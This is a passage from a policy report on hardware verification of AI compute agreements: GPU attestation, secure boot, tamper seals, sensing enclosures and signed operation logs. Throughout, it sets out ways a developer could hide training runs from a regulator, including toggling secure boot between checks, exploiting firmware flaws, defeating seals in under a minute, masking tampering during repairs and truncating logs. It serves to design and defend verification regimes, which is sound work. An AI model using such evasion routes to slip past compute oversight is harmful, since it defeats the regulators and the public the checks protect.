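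Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes a result that shows the checker whether the nonce and measurements matched, whether the certificates were still valid, and whether secure boot and the debugging facilities were enabled. The debugging status matters because engineers use these facilities to examine and control a chip while it runs.

Chips that nobody has tampered with can fail this test. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. According to an Nvidia advisory, older drivers treat the repaired chip as a mismatch, and a driver update fixes this. If one accelerator in a hundred had such a repair and the developer was slow to update its drivers, the regulator would receive 1,000 false alarms in every round of checks. A firm could hide real tampering among them, so the regulator has reason to require current drivers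 and keep a list of repaired chips.

The regulator does not have to leave the checking to Nvidia. The IETF, a standards body, describes a public Nvidia service from which anyone can download the reference values, and Intel (2026) runs its own service that checks reports from Nvidia GPUs. The reference values still come from Nvidia, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that parties who distrust the manufacturer could produce their own by simulating a compliant start-up together.

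### The standards behind it

Computer industry standards cover most of these steps. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or firmware doing the same job, that stores keys and holds registers such as R. It usually serves a computer's main processor.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) needs less hardware. Each boot stage combines its own secret with a hash of the next stage's code and passes on the result as a new secret. The next stage derives its keys from that secret, so altered code ends up with a different key, which the existing certificate does not cover. The H100 similarly derives the key that signs its reports from measurements of its early firmware and security fuses.

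The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that specifies how a checker asks a device for certificates and measurements and how the device delivers them. In the process Gupta describes, a checker collects measurements from every device in a server after a cold start or a firmware update, and uses SPDM to trace each device's certificate back to a trusted root.

### What current accelerators support

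Nvidia's public documentation covers the whole sequence, from signed firmware to reference values. Its Fleet Intelligence software comes close to the daily remote check that a regulator would want. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for data-centre operators and has since released it free to all owners and users of its data-centre GPUs. A small program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, the checks run daily or on demand, and operators can download a report on the whole fleet. The checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper GPUs such as the H100.

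Fleet Intelligence could produce 100,000 results a day for the developer in the example. But Nvidia built it for operators to check their own machines, and the developer decides whether to install it and on which servers. The regulator could not tell from the passing results alone that 5,000 accelerators were missing. It would need its own list of serial numbers and would have to treat a missing report as a failed check.

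Large training runs also depend on the equipment that connects the chips. The 4 March version of Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2026) covers SPDM attestation for the NVLink 6 switch and several network cards. Support for groups of GPUs has also improved. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's secure mode could not yet protect work spread over several GPUs, but Intel's June documentation lists attestation of multiple H100 or B200 GPUs together with the virtual machine that uses them. A run above 10^26 operations would involve thousands of such machines, and the regulator would have to combine their reports.

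AMD has published less. The May 2026 firmware notes for its MI300X accelerator list a root-of-trust component among the parts of each update, but they do not describe a way for an outsider to check a chip's measurements (AMD 2026). AMD does provide a way to do this for its MA35D card, and its *SPDM Attestation* explains how the card reports measurements and how AMD packages the reference values. AMD therefore has experience with the method, but the regulator could not assume that a fleet of MI300X chips supports it.

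Less information is available about Google's TPUs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* names Google among the chip designers that have built or announced some version of Confidential Computing, a set of protections for data in use that includes secure boot. That is far less than a documented procedure a regulator could follow.

### Why secure boot must at least be tamper-evident

The same study makes secure boot a precondition for every on-chip check it proposes, because a developer that controls a chip's firmware also controls what the chip records and reports while that firmware runs. The study therefore requires secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can practically disable or undermine it in secret, physically or digitally. The chip must also hold a private key that the owner cannot read or overwrite without leaving a trace. Tamper-proofing would help but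 is not essential. Without it, inspectors have to examine chips at random.

Switching off an optional protection counts as tampering under this definition, even if the manufacturer supplies the switch. Hardware often lets its owner disable secure boot. Suppose the developer turns secure boot off on 1 March, uses its own firmware for a 29-day run, and turns secure boot back on the day before a monthly check on 31 March. The developer has broken no seal and forged no signature, and the report from the check correctly shows that secure boot is on.

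Daily checks make this harder, but the developer could still swap firmware between them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several ways to close the gap:

- The manufacturer could remove the off switch through a firmware update. Some have tried this before, and their updates had exploitable flaws.
- A counter built into the chip could advance with every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware, and never go back.
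- The checker could send challenges at random moments and demand an answer faster than the owner could restore the approved firmware.
- The checker could give the chip a password at start-up, to keep only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A chip that cannot return the password has restarted since.
- Electricity meters outside the chip could confirm that it ran without a break.

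The counter gives the clearest evidence, since an honest owner has little reason to run unsigned firmware, but the counter requires new hardware. The password needs less from the chip, but data centres restart servers for ordinary reasons, and the developer would have to explain each restart. All of these are proposals, and Nvidia's attestation reports none of them.

### What a correct report leaves open

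A chip that under-reports its operations can still produce a genuine attestation. Gu and colleagues point out that secure boot cannot guarantee that signed firmware is free of flaws, or that the manufacturer has not withdrawn it. Measurement can show that the chip loaded the file Nvidia published under a certain version number, but somebody has to read the code to find out whether it counts operations correctly. Measurement also covers only the code that loaded, so records of the chip's work after start-up need their own protection.

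Nvidia keeps most of its firmware secret, and even the scope of the measurements can puzzle outsiders. One user who was studying the H100's attestation process went to Nvidia's developer forum to ask *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

Shorter programs are easier to examine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* contrasts Linux, which has millions of lines of code and in which people found more than 1,000 security flaws in recent years, with open-source programs of tens of thousands of lines that can keep workloads separate on a shared machine. It also mentions open-source designs for roots of trust. A regulator that relied on one would have to confirm that the manufacturer had actually connected it to the rest of the chip.

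A flaw in approved firmware is more dangerous than a false signature because exploiting it may leave no trace. The seals stay intact, and if the attack changes only what happens after start-up, the measurements still match. If somebody later finds signs of the attack, the developer can blame an intruder or a bug.

Suppose that for a firmware flaw the chance of finding the tampering is 0.3, the chances of proving it deliberate and of tracing it to the firm are 0.5 each, and the chance of a penalty after that is 0.9. The overall chance that the firm is penalized is then about 0.07, so the penalty has to be about 15 times the gain to deter tampering, compared with 1.5 times when every step is likely to succeed. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much weak evidence reduces deterrence.

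A developer with a stolen key could also sign false reports. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six assumptions behind trust in a chip's reports. The chip's design must be secure, and the factory must have followed it. The key must not have leaked during manufacture, and someone with physical access must not be able to extract it cheaply. The chip must not leak secrets while it computes, and nobody must be able to forge its reports.

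The assumption about physical access is the hardest to accept when the possible attacker owns the chips. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's security model for the H100 excludes attacks that involve opening the chip package, on the grounds that they are highly impractical. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, lists the exclusion of physical attacks among the gaps in today's commercial accelerators. It adds that Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the server's main processor to keep memory separate and to verify code, which gives an attacker a second chip to target. Protecting the key against physical attack therefore depends partly on enclosures and seals.

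### A mixed security record

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the record of hardware security features mixed at best. Individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly bypassed the protections of leading companies, including Intel, Apple and Nvidia. The study cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024, about one a week, in Intel's and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and hardware roots of trust.

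That figure covers two companies best known for general-purpose processors, and it does not show how many of the flaws would have let an owner falsify a report. Companies that search harder also find more flaws. The study notes that security has improved in some cases, such as iPhones, where bypassing secure boot was common in the early and mid-2010s but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone years without an update.

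New flaws keep appearing. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed flaws that its own staff and outside auditors had found in its server processors, including one in a debugging interface. In August, AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* reported that flaws in shared TPM code could let someone with high-level access to a machine falsify attestation keys. Both notices concern processors rather than AI accelerators, but a server's main processor often helps check the accelerators attached to it.

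The study also criticises how companies test their chips, citing security researchers who said that hardware firms seldom invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. When the study appeared in 2025, Nvidia had no programme to reward people for reporting flaws, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000. A developer that expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a secret run could easily pay more for a flaw nobody else knew about.

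The study concludes that security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though it allows that they may turn out to be secure enough. It judges them against a state determined to hide a violation. Their poor security record is less worrying for a domestic developer that mainly wants to avoid legal trouble.

### Patches, revoked keys and independent checks

Defenders of on-chip checks can reply that a flaw can be fixed once it is discovered. After the manufacturer fixes it, the regulator can remove the old version from the list of acceptable firmware. A chip still running the old version then fails its next attestation, and rollback protection prevents the developer from returning to that version after an update. In the TPM case, AMD began sending fixes to computer makers in May 2026, three months before it published the notice, although some products did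 not receive theirs until August.

A flaw that the developer knows about and the manufacturer does not can stay unpatched for years, and no one can fix a flaw in read-only start-up code without replacing the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so replacing 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion. A regulator would more likely keep the chips in service, trust their reports less and inspect them more often.

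Revocation limits the harm from stolen keys, but only after somebody discovers the theft. Once Nvidia revokes a chip's certificate, the checker rejects that chip's reports. A single stolen key is also of little use, because a developer that wanted to hide a tenth of its fleet would need 10,000 keys, each from a different chip. Theft of the manufacturer's own signing key would do much more harm, because the thief could approve altered firmware for every chip that trusts that key.

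The best protection against an undiscovered flaw is a check that does not depend on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is on-chip security. Two others use separate devices to record the data passing between chips or measure physical properties such as power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If the chip's report and a power meter would each miss a certain kind of cheating 40 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both would miss it only 16 per cent of the time. This calculation does not apply to two checks that rely on the same manufacturer's firmware, because a single flaw could defeat both.

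## Seals and enclosures for chips and servers

Signed firmware and attestation make it hard to run altered software on an accelerator, but they rely on nobody having opened the server and interfered with the chip. Seals and enclosures can provide evidence of whether anyone has. The developer in the example keeps its 100,000 accelerators in servers of eight, so sealing every lid would take 12,500 seals.

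### What makes a seal work

A useful seal is hard to copy, hard to remove intact, and matched to a record that an inspector made when fitting it. A developer that can copy the seal can tear the original, alter the server and fit a duplicate. If the seal comes off undamaged, the developer can put it back after altering the server. Without a record, an inspector can't tell whether an intact seal is the one originally fitted.

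The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors seal nuclear material and equipment, sets similar requirements. According to *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada et al., 2024), the agency wants every seal to have an identity that inspectors can measure but nobody can reproduce, and a wire that nobody can remove and replace unnoticed. No commercial loop seal meets this standard.

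The regulator also has to control the records and the supply of seals. Otherwise, the developer's own technicians could open any server, fit a new seal and update the records to match.

### Numbers, scratches and photographs

The simplest seal is an adhesive label with a printed number. The inspector records which number is on which server, and on a later visit checks that the numbers match and that the labels have no tears or lifted edges. These labels are cheap, but anyone with a good printer can print a duplicate.

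A random pattern is much harder to reproduce. For more than 45 years, the IAEA has used a metal cup seal with two small halves that close around the ends of a wire. Before a seal goes into the field, staff mark it with a number and random scratches and record the marks. According to the IAEA, inspectors distribute and verify more than 15,000 of these seals and bring the used ones back to headquarters for examination. A regulator that did the same with servers would have to wait for its results and fit a new seal after every check.

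The agency's newer seal avoids this. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with a unique pattern etched into the surface. When an inspector fits one, a device with a special lens and light takes three reference photographs, according to Nuclear Engineering International. On a later visit, the inspector takes new photographs to compare with them. The seal needs no battery and attaches without tools, and the IAEA says that inspectors can verify it on the spot. If each check took three minutes, one inspector would need 625 hours, or nearly 16 working weeks, to check all 12,500 servers, so a regulator would probably check a sample.

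Seals can also give false alarms. White and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built a transparent plastic seal full of coloured beads that turn black on contact with air. The arrangement of the beads identifies the seal, and the colour shows whether somebody has pierced it or pulled out the wire. Of the 83 seals they assembled for testing, one changed colour before use and four more did when the team threaded the wire. At that rate, the developer's servers would need about 750 replacement seals before the scheme began.

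The seals also darkened with heat and age. At 55 °C, they darkened visibly within four days. At room temperature, they could become dark enough within three or four months for an inspector to suspect tampering. They still turned fully black when the team drilled into them, but an inspector would have found it harder to tell an old seal from a broken one. A seal for the warm side of a server would need months of testing at the temperature it would face there.

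### The Los Alamos tests

The largest published tests of seals come from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports that his team there studied 244 designs in detail. They ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. The team counted a seal as defeated if one well-practised person, using only low-tech methods, could open and restore or replace it without the normal inspection noticing. It defeated all of them. These are its figures for the fastest method on each seal:

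| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the method | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

A seal's price was a poor guide to how long it took to defeat. The correlation was only 0.10, and each extra dollar added an average of 0.3 seconds. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) had already found that high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many low-tech ones.

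At the median defeat time, one practised person could defeat the seals on 1,250 servers, a tenth of the developer's fleet, in about 15 hours. Ordinary seals therefore make tampering almost no harder. The developer would also have to alter the accelerators, keep its staff quiet and avoid the cameras, which are likely to be much harder.

The tests have limits. The team ran blind or double-blind trials with real users or inspectors for only 7 per cent of its 393 methods, and less formal trials for another 7 per cent. It relied on its own judgement for the 34 per cent that had no user to test against. The seals are also at least 20 years old. The results are still bad enough that a regulator should assume any seal is weak until testers have tried and failed to defeat it.

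Better inspection would help a good deal. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60 per cent of the attack methods, and feasible but more demanding ones for another 27 per cent. Most of the simple ones changed how people fit and check seals. He recommends training inspectors on samples of attacked seals, so that they know what to look for. In 2002, however, he and his colleagues reported that users almost never made such changes.

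White and colleagues add that a good sealing programme replaces seals periodically, because a seal left in place for years gives an attacker more time to plan. Replacing every seal on the developer's servers once a year would mean fitting about 50 each working day.

### Electronic seals

An electronic seal can monitor its own wire continuously. White and colleagues are working with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a version of their seal containing a small chip that an inspector can read from a distance. The chip identifies the seal and shows whether the wire is intact. In a data centre, an inspector could check a row of servers without touching them.

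Electronic seals still have the basic weakness that Johnston sees in conventional ones. After detecting an intrusion, the seal has to preserve the evidence until somebody inspects it, which gives the intruder time to hide the evidence or replace the seal. He proposes storing something in the seal at the start that tampering would destroy. For example, an inspector might load a secret number into the seal, which would erase it if anyone broke the seal's loop. The developer could not restore the number without knowing what it was. His team had built nearly two dozen mechanical and electronic prototypes on this principle. They could also provide proof that the inspector had checked the seal, which matters when one person has hundreds to check in a week.

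### Enclosures that produce a key

The same idea can protect the key an accelerator uses to sign its reports. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number that nobody can obtain by building a second copy. Many chips already use their memory cells this way. O'Gara and colleagues note that a memory-cell PUF does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering, but a PUF built into the enclosure can.

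The walls of the enclosure contain a fine conductive mesh. Whenever the server starts, a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties and calculates a key from them, which the accelerator needs to decrypt its own signing key. The calculated key does not exist while the power is off, so the enclosure needs no battery. Drilling through a wall changes the measurements, so the circuit calculates the wrong key and the accelerator can no longer sign reports. The regulator can detect the damage remotely because the server stops producing valid reports.

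Measurements of an undamaged mesh also vary slightly with temperature and age, so the calculation must tolerate small errors. A simple method stores one bit of the key as five identical bits and combines them by XOR with five bits measured from the mesh. XOR gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ.

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Key bit 1, repeated | 11111 |
| Mesh when new | 10110 |
| Stored result of combining them | 01001 |
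| Mesh later, with one bit changed by heat | 10010 |
| Combined with the stored result | 11011, mostly 1s, so the key bit is 1 |
| Mesh after drilling | 01010 |
| Combined with the stored result | 00011, mostly 0s, so the key bit is wrong |

A 256-bit key needs 256 such groups, and an error in any one group makes the whole key wrong. If heat changes each measured bit with a probability of 1 per cent, about one start-up in 400 fails. At 5 per cent, about one in four fails. Real designs can use more efficient error correction, but the designer still has to choose how much change to accept, and an enclosure that tolerates a wide range of temperatures may also fail to detect a small hole.

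Petrie and Aarne mention that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that once the server has its key, the same circuit could switch to monitoring the mesh and delete the key if anything changes.

### Radio and electrical sensing

Sensors can also monitor the space inside an enclosure. One design sends radio waves around the interior and records how they reflect from the walls and components. A hole, or a tool pushed through it, changes the reflections. The system compares each reading with one taken when the enclosure was closed and treats a large enough difference as tampering.

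Other designs measure the resistance of a mesh or the capacitance of a long conductor wound around the enclosure. Capacitance is the amount of charge a conductor holds at a given voltage, and it changes when another object comes close.

Petrie and Aarne note that tests of the radio prototype they cite used only metal probes. Those tests leave open how well it would detect plastic or glass tools, and how it would perform around a server whose temperature rises and falls with its workload. O'Gara and colleagues say that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on the high-performance chips that AI training requires.

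### Where to put the boundary

A protective boundary could surround a single chip, the board that carries it, a tray, a rack or a whole hall. The choice determines how many boundaries a regulator must check and how many accelerators come under suspicion when somebody opens one. For the developer's fleet, the options compare as follows:

| Boundary | Number needed | Accelerators inside | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
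|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | 1 | The manufacturer can add it early | All the heat must pass through it |
| Board | 100,000 | 1 | Also covers the chip's power supply and connectors | Each board design needs its own enclosure |
| Server or tray | 12,500 | 8 | One lid to seal | Many ordinary repairs require opening it |
| Rack | About 1,390 | 72 | Can follow standard rack dimensions | Something inside is usually broken |
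| Hall | A few | Tens of thousands | Doors and cameras already exist | Staff go in every day |

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and install, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. However, a larger surface leaves more room for flaws, and an attacker who gets through it reaches many chips at once. Tampering with an enclosure on the chip itself would probably require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and repair microscopic circuits. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, reports that laboratories rent out these machines for about a hundred dollars an hour, so a large firm's main cost would be the skilled work on each chip.

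*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists video surveillance, seals, special packaging and possibly remote attestation under tamper-evident chips. The main weakness of a seal as evidence is that a torn label does not show who tore it, and cameras can help with this. Most data centres already have cameras, but the regulator would need its own cameras or secure access to the recordings.

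O'Gara and colleagues suggest making components check one another's identity and stop working if placed in a new combination. This would stop the developer from moving accelerators out of sealed servers and into unregistered ones. An honest technician replacing a faulty part would also need authorisation to pair the new part with the rest of the server.

### Heat and cables

Most research on tamper protection has dealt with small devices such as smart cards, which use very little power. An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so eight of them can produce almost as much as ten small space heaters. An enclosure has to release this heat while keeping out tools that could be used to tamper with the chips.

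Engineers often protect a small security device by encasing it in epoxy resin. The rise in temperature across a layer of material is

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, t the thickness of the layer, A its area and k how well the material conducts heat. Take a chip with a face of 16 square centimetres. At 1,200 watts, a tenth of a millimetre of ordinary epoxy, with k of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, would add some 375 °C and destroy the chip. A material that conducts 25 times as well would add 15 °C, which a cooling system might manage.

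Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to get heat out of an enclosed chip. A very thin, highly conductive barrier could go between the chip and its cooler. Alternatively, the enclosure could contain both the chip and its cooler, and the heat would leave through the wall. In an air-cooled server, the air could pass through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and radio sensors could detect damage to the foam. In a liquid-cooled server, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

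Cables create another set of openings. Designers pack accelerators closely together to keep the cables between them short, since longer ones cost more and slow communication, so a bulky enclosure could reduce performance. Anything that crosses the boundary is also open to interception or alteration unless the chips encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power this would take:

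| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the accelerator and its memory | 3,000 GB | About 11 per cent |
| Between accelerators, over Nvidia's NVLink connections | 900 GB | About 3 per cent |
| To the wider network, over the PCIe connection | 128 GB | About 0.5 per cent |

These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits could lower them. For the developer in the example, they favour a boundary around the whole server, because the NVLink connections between the server's eight H100s stay inside it. In newer systems, NVLink connects all 72 accelerators in a rack, so the rack is a more natural boundary.

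### Repairs and innocent broken seals

Technicians regularly open servers for legitimate reasons. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the run roughly 200 times in 54 days, equivalent to an annual failure rate of about 8 per cent per accelerator. Newer hardware may fail more or less often, and a restart can clear some faults without anyone opening a server, so the table also includes a rate of 2 per cent. If failures are independent and each accelerator needs r repairs a year, the chance that an enclosure holding n accelerators needs opening within a year is 1 − e^(−r × n).

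| Repairs per accelerator per year | Openings across the fleet | Chance for a server of 8 | Chance for a rack of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2,000 a year, or 5 to 6 a day | 15 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 0.08 | 8,000 a year, or 22 a day | 47 per cent | Over 99 per cent |

Faulty fans, drives, cables and power supplies would add to these numbers. A broken seal is therefore an everyday event in a fleet of this size and is weak evidence of an offence by itself. If the regulator treated each one as a suspected offence, it would soon stop investigating them properly.

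Repair statistics would help detect tampering only if the developer opened extra servers. If honest repairs were known to average 8,000 a year, random variation would usually be less than 200 either way, so 1,250 additional openings would be obvious. In practice, the honest rate is uncertain because failure rates vary with the age and batch of the hardware. A careful cheat would also avoid extra openings by altering servers during genuine repairs.

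The regulator therefore needs evidence of what happened during each repair. The developer could submit the error messages that preceded the repair, keep the failed part and film the work. An independent person could photograph the old seal, watch the repair and fit a new one. The server would then have to pass a new attestation. Petrie and Aarne include such rules in their plan for a tamper-evident enclosure to prevent anyone from using maintenance to disguise tampering.

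Experience with bank security equipment suggests that supervising maintenance is not enough on its own. Anderson considers the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent, because the accompanying guard seldom understands the engineer's work. By about 2000, the better equipment kept batteries and other replaceable parts outside the sealed core. A server could likewise keep its fans, drives and power supplies outside the seal, with only the accelerators and their immediate circuits inside.

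Technicians would then rarely need to open a small sealed unit. They could send a failed unit whole to the manufacturer, and the regulator would only have to confirm that it arrived. Larger enclosures could contain spare accelerators instead. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks than in the grid networks of Google's TPUs, where one failed device disrupts the routes between others. But spares are expensive, and a rack of 72 would lose about 17 accelerators over three years at 8 failures per 100 a year, and about four even at 2 per 100.

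### Enclosures that react

Banks have used tamper response for decades in hardware security modules, the small armoured computers that protect customers' PINs. According to Anderson, opening the lid of an early model cut the power to the memory that held the keys, so maintenance crews erased the keys whenever they changed the batteries, and the bank's staff had to reload them.

Later models added meshes. IBM's 4758, a leading module of the early 2000s, had a metal shield inside a flexible sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors. A layer of similar material covered the sheet to make the conductors hard for an attacker to find. Anderson and his students studied the device from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, but they did find exploitable flaws in the commands that its banking software accepted. A strong enclosure on an accelerator would likewise not fix weaknesses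 in its firmware.

Erasing the signing key stops a chip from producing false reports, but the chip can still compute. Petrie and colleagues describe an optional stronger response, in which the enclosure blows many microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. The manufacturer would have to design these fuses into the chip, whereas capacitors that damage it with excess voltage would be easier to add to existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider a third method, igniting a thin reactive layer on the chip, more experimental.

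Sensors have to keep working when the power is off, or an attacker could unplug the server before tampering with it. Each enclosure therefore needs a battery, and perhaps an uninterrupted power supply during shipping. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the regulator can investigate any that stop sending it.

### The four levels of FIPS 140

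The US government's FIPS 140 standard gives buyers a way to compare cryptographic devices. It divides physical protection into four levels, which in simplified form are:

| Level | Physical protection | Rough equivalent on a server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components | A standard case |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering | A photographed seal on the lid |
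| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases its keys when somebody opens a cover | A lid switch connected to the key memory |
| 4 | Sensors that detect entry from any direction and erase the keys, with protection against extreme temperatures and voltages | A mesh around the whole board |

According to Anderson, IBM engineers proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three and the sixth. This left a large gap between levels 3 and 4, and many of the better commercial products fell between the two. Experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack. The current version, FIPS 140-3, came into force in 2019 and takes most of its content from international standards.

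In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the makers revealed little about the devices' defences, and it was unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state.

A compliance-minded developer needs something close to level 2, but with seals that have survived serious testing. Level 2 alone is a weak standard, since the Los Alamos team easily defeated the seals it examined. O'Gara and colleagues suggest new standards modelled on FIPS 140 that would account for the heat and speed of AI hardware, with regular audits to check that chips meet them.

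### Cost, false alarms and development time

False alarms do more harm when the enclosure responds more strongly to suspected tampering. If it erases a key, the accelerator cannot report until somebody checks it and issues a new key. At the earlier rate of 1,000 false alarms a year, destroying a $30,000 chip each time would cost the developer $30 million a year.

Anderson considers temperature the worst problem, ahead of vibration and electrical interference. Some modules erase themselves in the cold so that an attacker can't freeze the memory, but air freight can also trigger this, because an aircraft's hold can reach −40 °C. He and his colleagues bought modules on eBay that arrived dead.

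Published estimates of development time cover different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | Adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure | 1 to 3 years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tamper-evident chips, feasibility "High" | 1 to 5 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tamper-proof chips that an intrusion destroys, feasibility "Medium" | 1 to 5 years |
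| CNAS | Its whole on-chip design, including tamper-proofing | 18 months to 4 years |

Scher and Thiergart's two time ranges are the same, but their ratings differ in how much invention the work requires. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the work needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. For both ratings, they assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their estimates quick and preliminary and have little confidence in most of them. CNAS sees adequate hardware security, particularly tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, as the main technical challenge in its own design.

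Ten person-years of research at $300,000 each would cost $3 million, a thousandth of the $3 billion price of the developer's accelerators. The price of each enclosure matters more. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept an increase in data-centre costs of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong support from senior leaders. Five per cent of the price of the accelerators alone would be $150 million, or $12,000 per server, which is ample for seals and cameras and may be enough for a simple enclosure.

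Equipping the chips in use would also take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that design changes to build the protection into new accelerators would take one to four years, and that the old chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total transition of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding enclosures to existing servers would be faster. Scher and Thiergart suggest one to two years to develop a secure processor and enclosure that fit beside an existing chip, and about another year to manufacture and install them. Seals could go on much sooner, since they require no change to the server.

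Prototypes for AI hardware have so far concentrated on measurement. Petrie and Aarne mention one that monitors an accelerator's power use in fine detail, but in April 2025 they still listed the enclosure as a future project. They want whoever develops the enclosure to provide evidence that it is secure and does not disrupt a data centre too much, ideally after specialists have tried to break it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers without help from chip companies could begin with reprogrammable chips called FPGAs. Attempts to break an enclosure could also show how much an attacker would have to spend on each additional device, which Petrie and Aarne find hard to estimate even for the best existing enclosures. If each accelerator had its own enclosure and the figure were $10,000, altering 10,000 accelerators, a tenth of the developer's fleet, would cost $100 million.

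## Signed logs that show when records are changed or missing

Seals can show whether somebody has opened a server, but they do not protect the records it has already produced, which may sit on the developer's own disks for months before a regulator asks for them. Entries in a signed log carry signatures and links to one another, so a checker can detect changes and deletions. The accuracy of the entries still depends on the firmware that counted the chip's operations.

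Suppose each of the developer's 100,000 accelerators writes a log entry every ten minutes, giving its serial number, the time and the number of operations it has performed since the last entry. For a chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, that number would be 2.4 × 10^17. Over 90 days, each chip would write 12,960 entries and the whole fleet about 1.3 billion. At 200 bytes per entry, the log would take up about 260 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk.

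Several protections can be added to such a log, each covering a gap that the earlier ones leave:

| Protection | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A signature on every entry | A changed figure | A deleted entry |
| The hash of the previous entry in every new one | A gap in the middle of the log | A log with its newest entries cut off |
| A counter that can only rise | Missing newest entries | Entries forged with a stolen key |
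| A new key after every entry | Changes to entries older than the theft | Forgeries made after the theft |
| Copies of the log's latest hash with outsiders | Two versions of the same log | Work that no chip ever logged |
| Regular messages and a count of chip-hours | Chips that stop logging | Wrong figures from faulty or altered firmware |

### Chains and counters

The chip links its log entries with a running hash, which it updates with each entry, as in firmware measurement. It includes the latest hash value in each entry before signing it.

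If the developer deletes entry 500, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches what comes before it. To repair the chain, the developer would have to sign every later entry again, which requires the chip's private key.

The end of the chain is easier to attack. If the developer removes the last 2,000 of a chip's 12,960 entries, the remaining 10,960 still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system with this kind of log, explains that a checker can't tell a shortened log from one that was always short unless they have the latest hash and the number of entries from another source.

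The chip can supply that number if it has a monotonic counter, a component whose value can rise but never fall, even when the power goes off. The regulator's server sends the chip a nonce, and the chip returns a signed reply giving its counter value as 12,960. The developer then has to account for the 2,000 missing entries. If every entry also includes the chip's lifetime total of operations, the regulator can subtract the last surviving total from the current one to find how many operations the missing entries covered. At the usual rate, that would be 4.8 × 10^20 operations.

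Such a counter is hard to build because the chip cannot save its running count of operations every time it changes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that saving to flash memory is slow and that frequent saving wears the memory out. They suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. Without the capacitor, the chip could round its count up each time it starts. This would slightly overstate the developer's work, but the developer would gain nothing by cutting the power. For rare events, such as the activation of a licence, the chip could burn one tiny fuse per event, which is hard to undo.

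### Keys that change after every entry

A developer that extracted a chip's permanent signing key could rewrite that chip's whole log from the first entry. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a way to limit the damage. The chip and a trusted machine, in this case the regulator's server, start with the same secret number, A_0. The chip uses its current secret to authenticate an entry, then replaces the secret with its hash and erases the old one:

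A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

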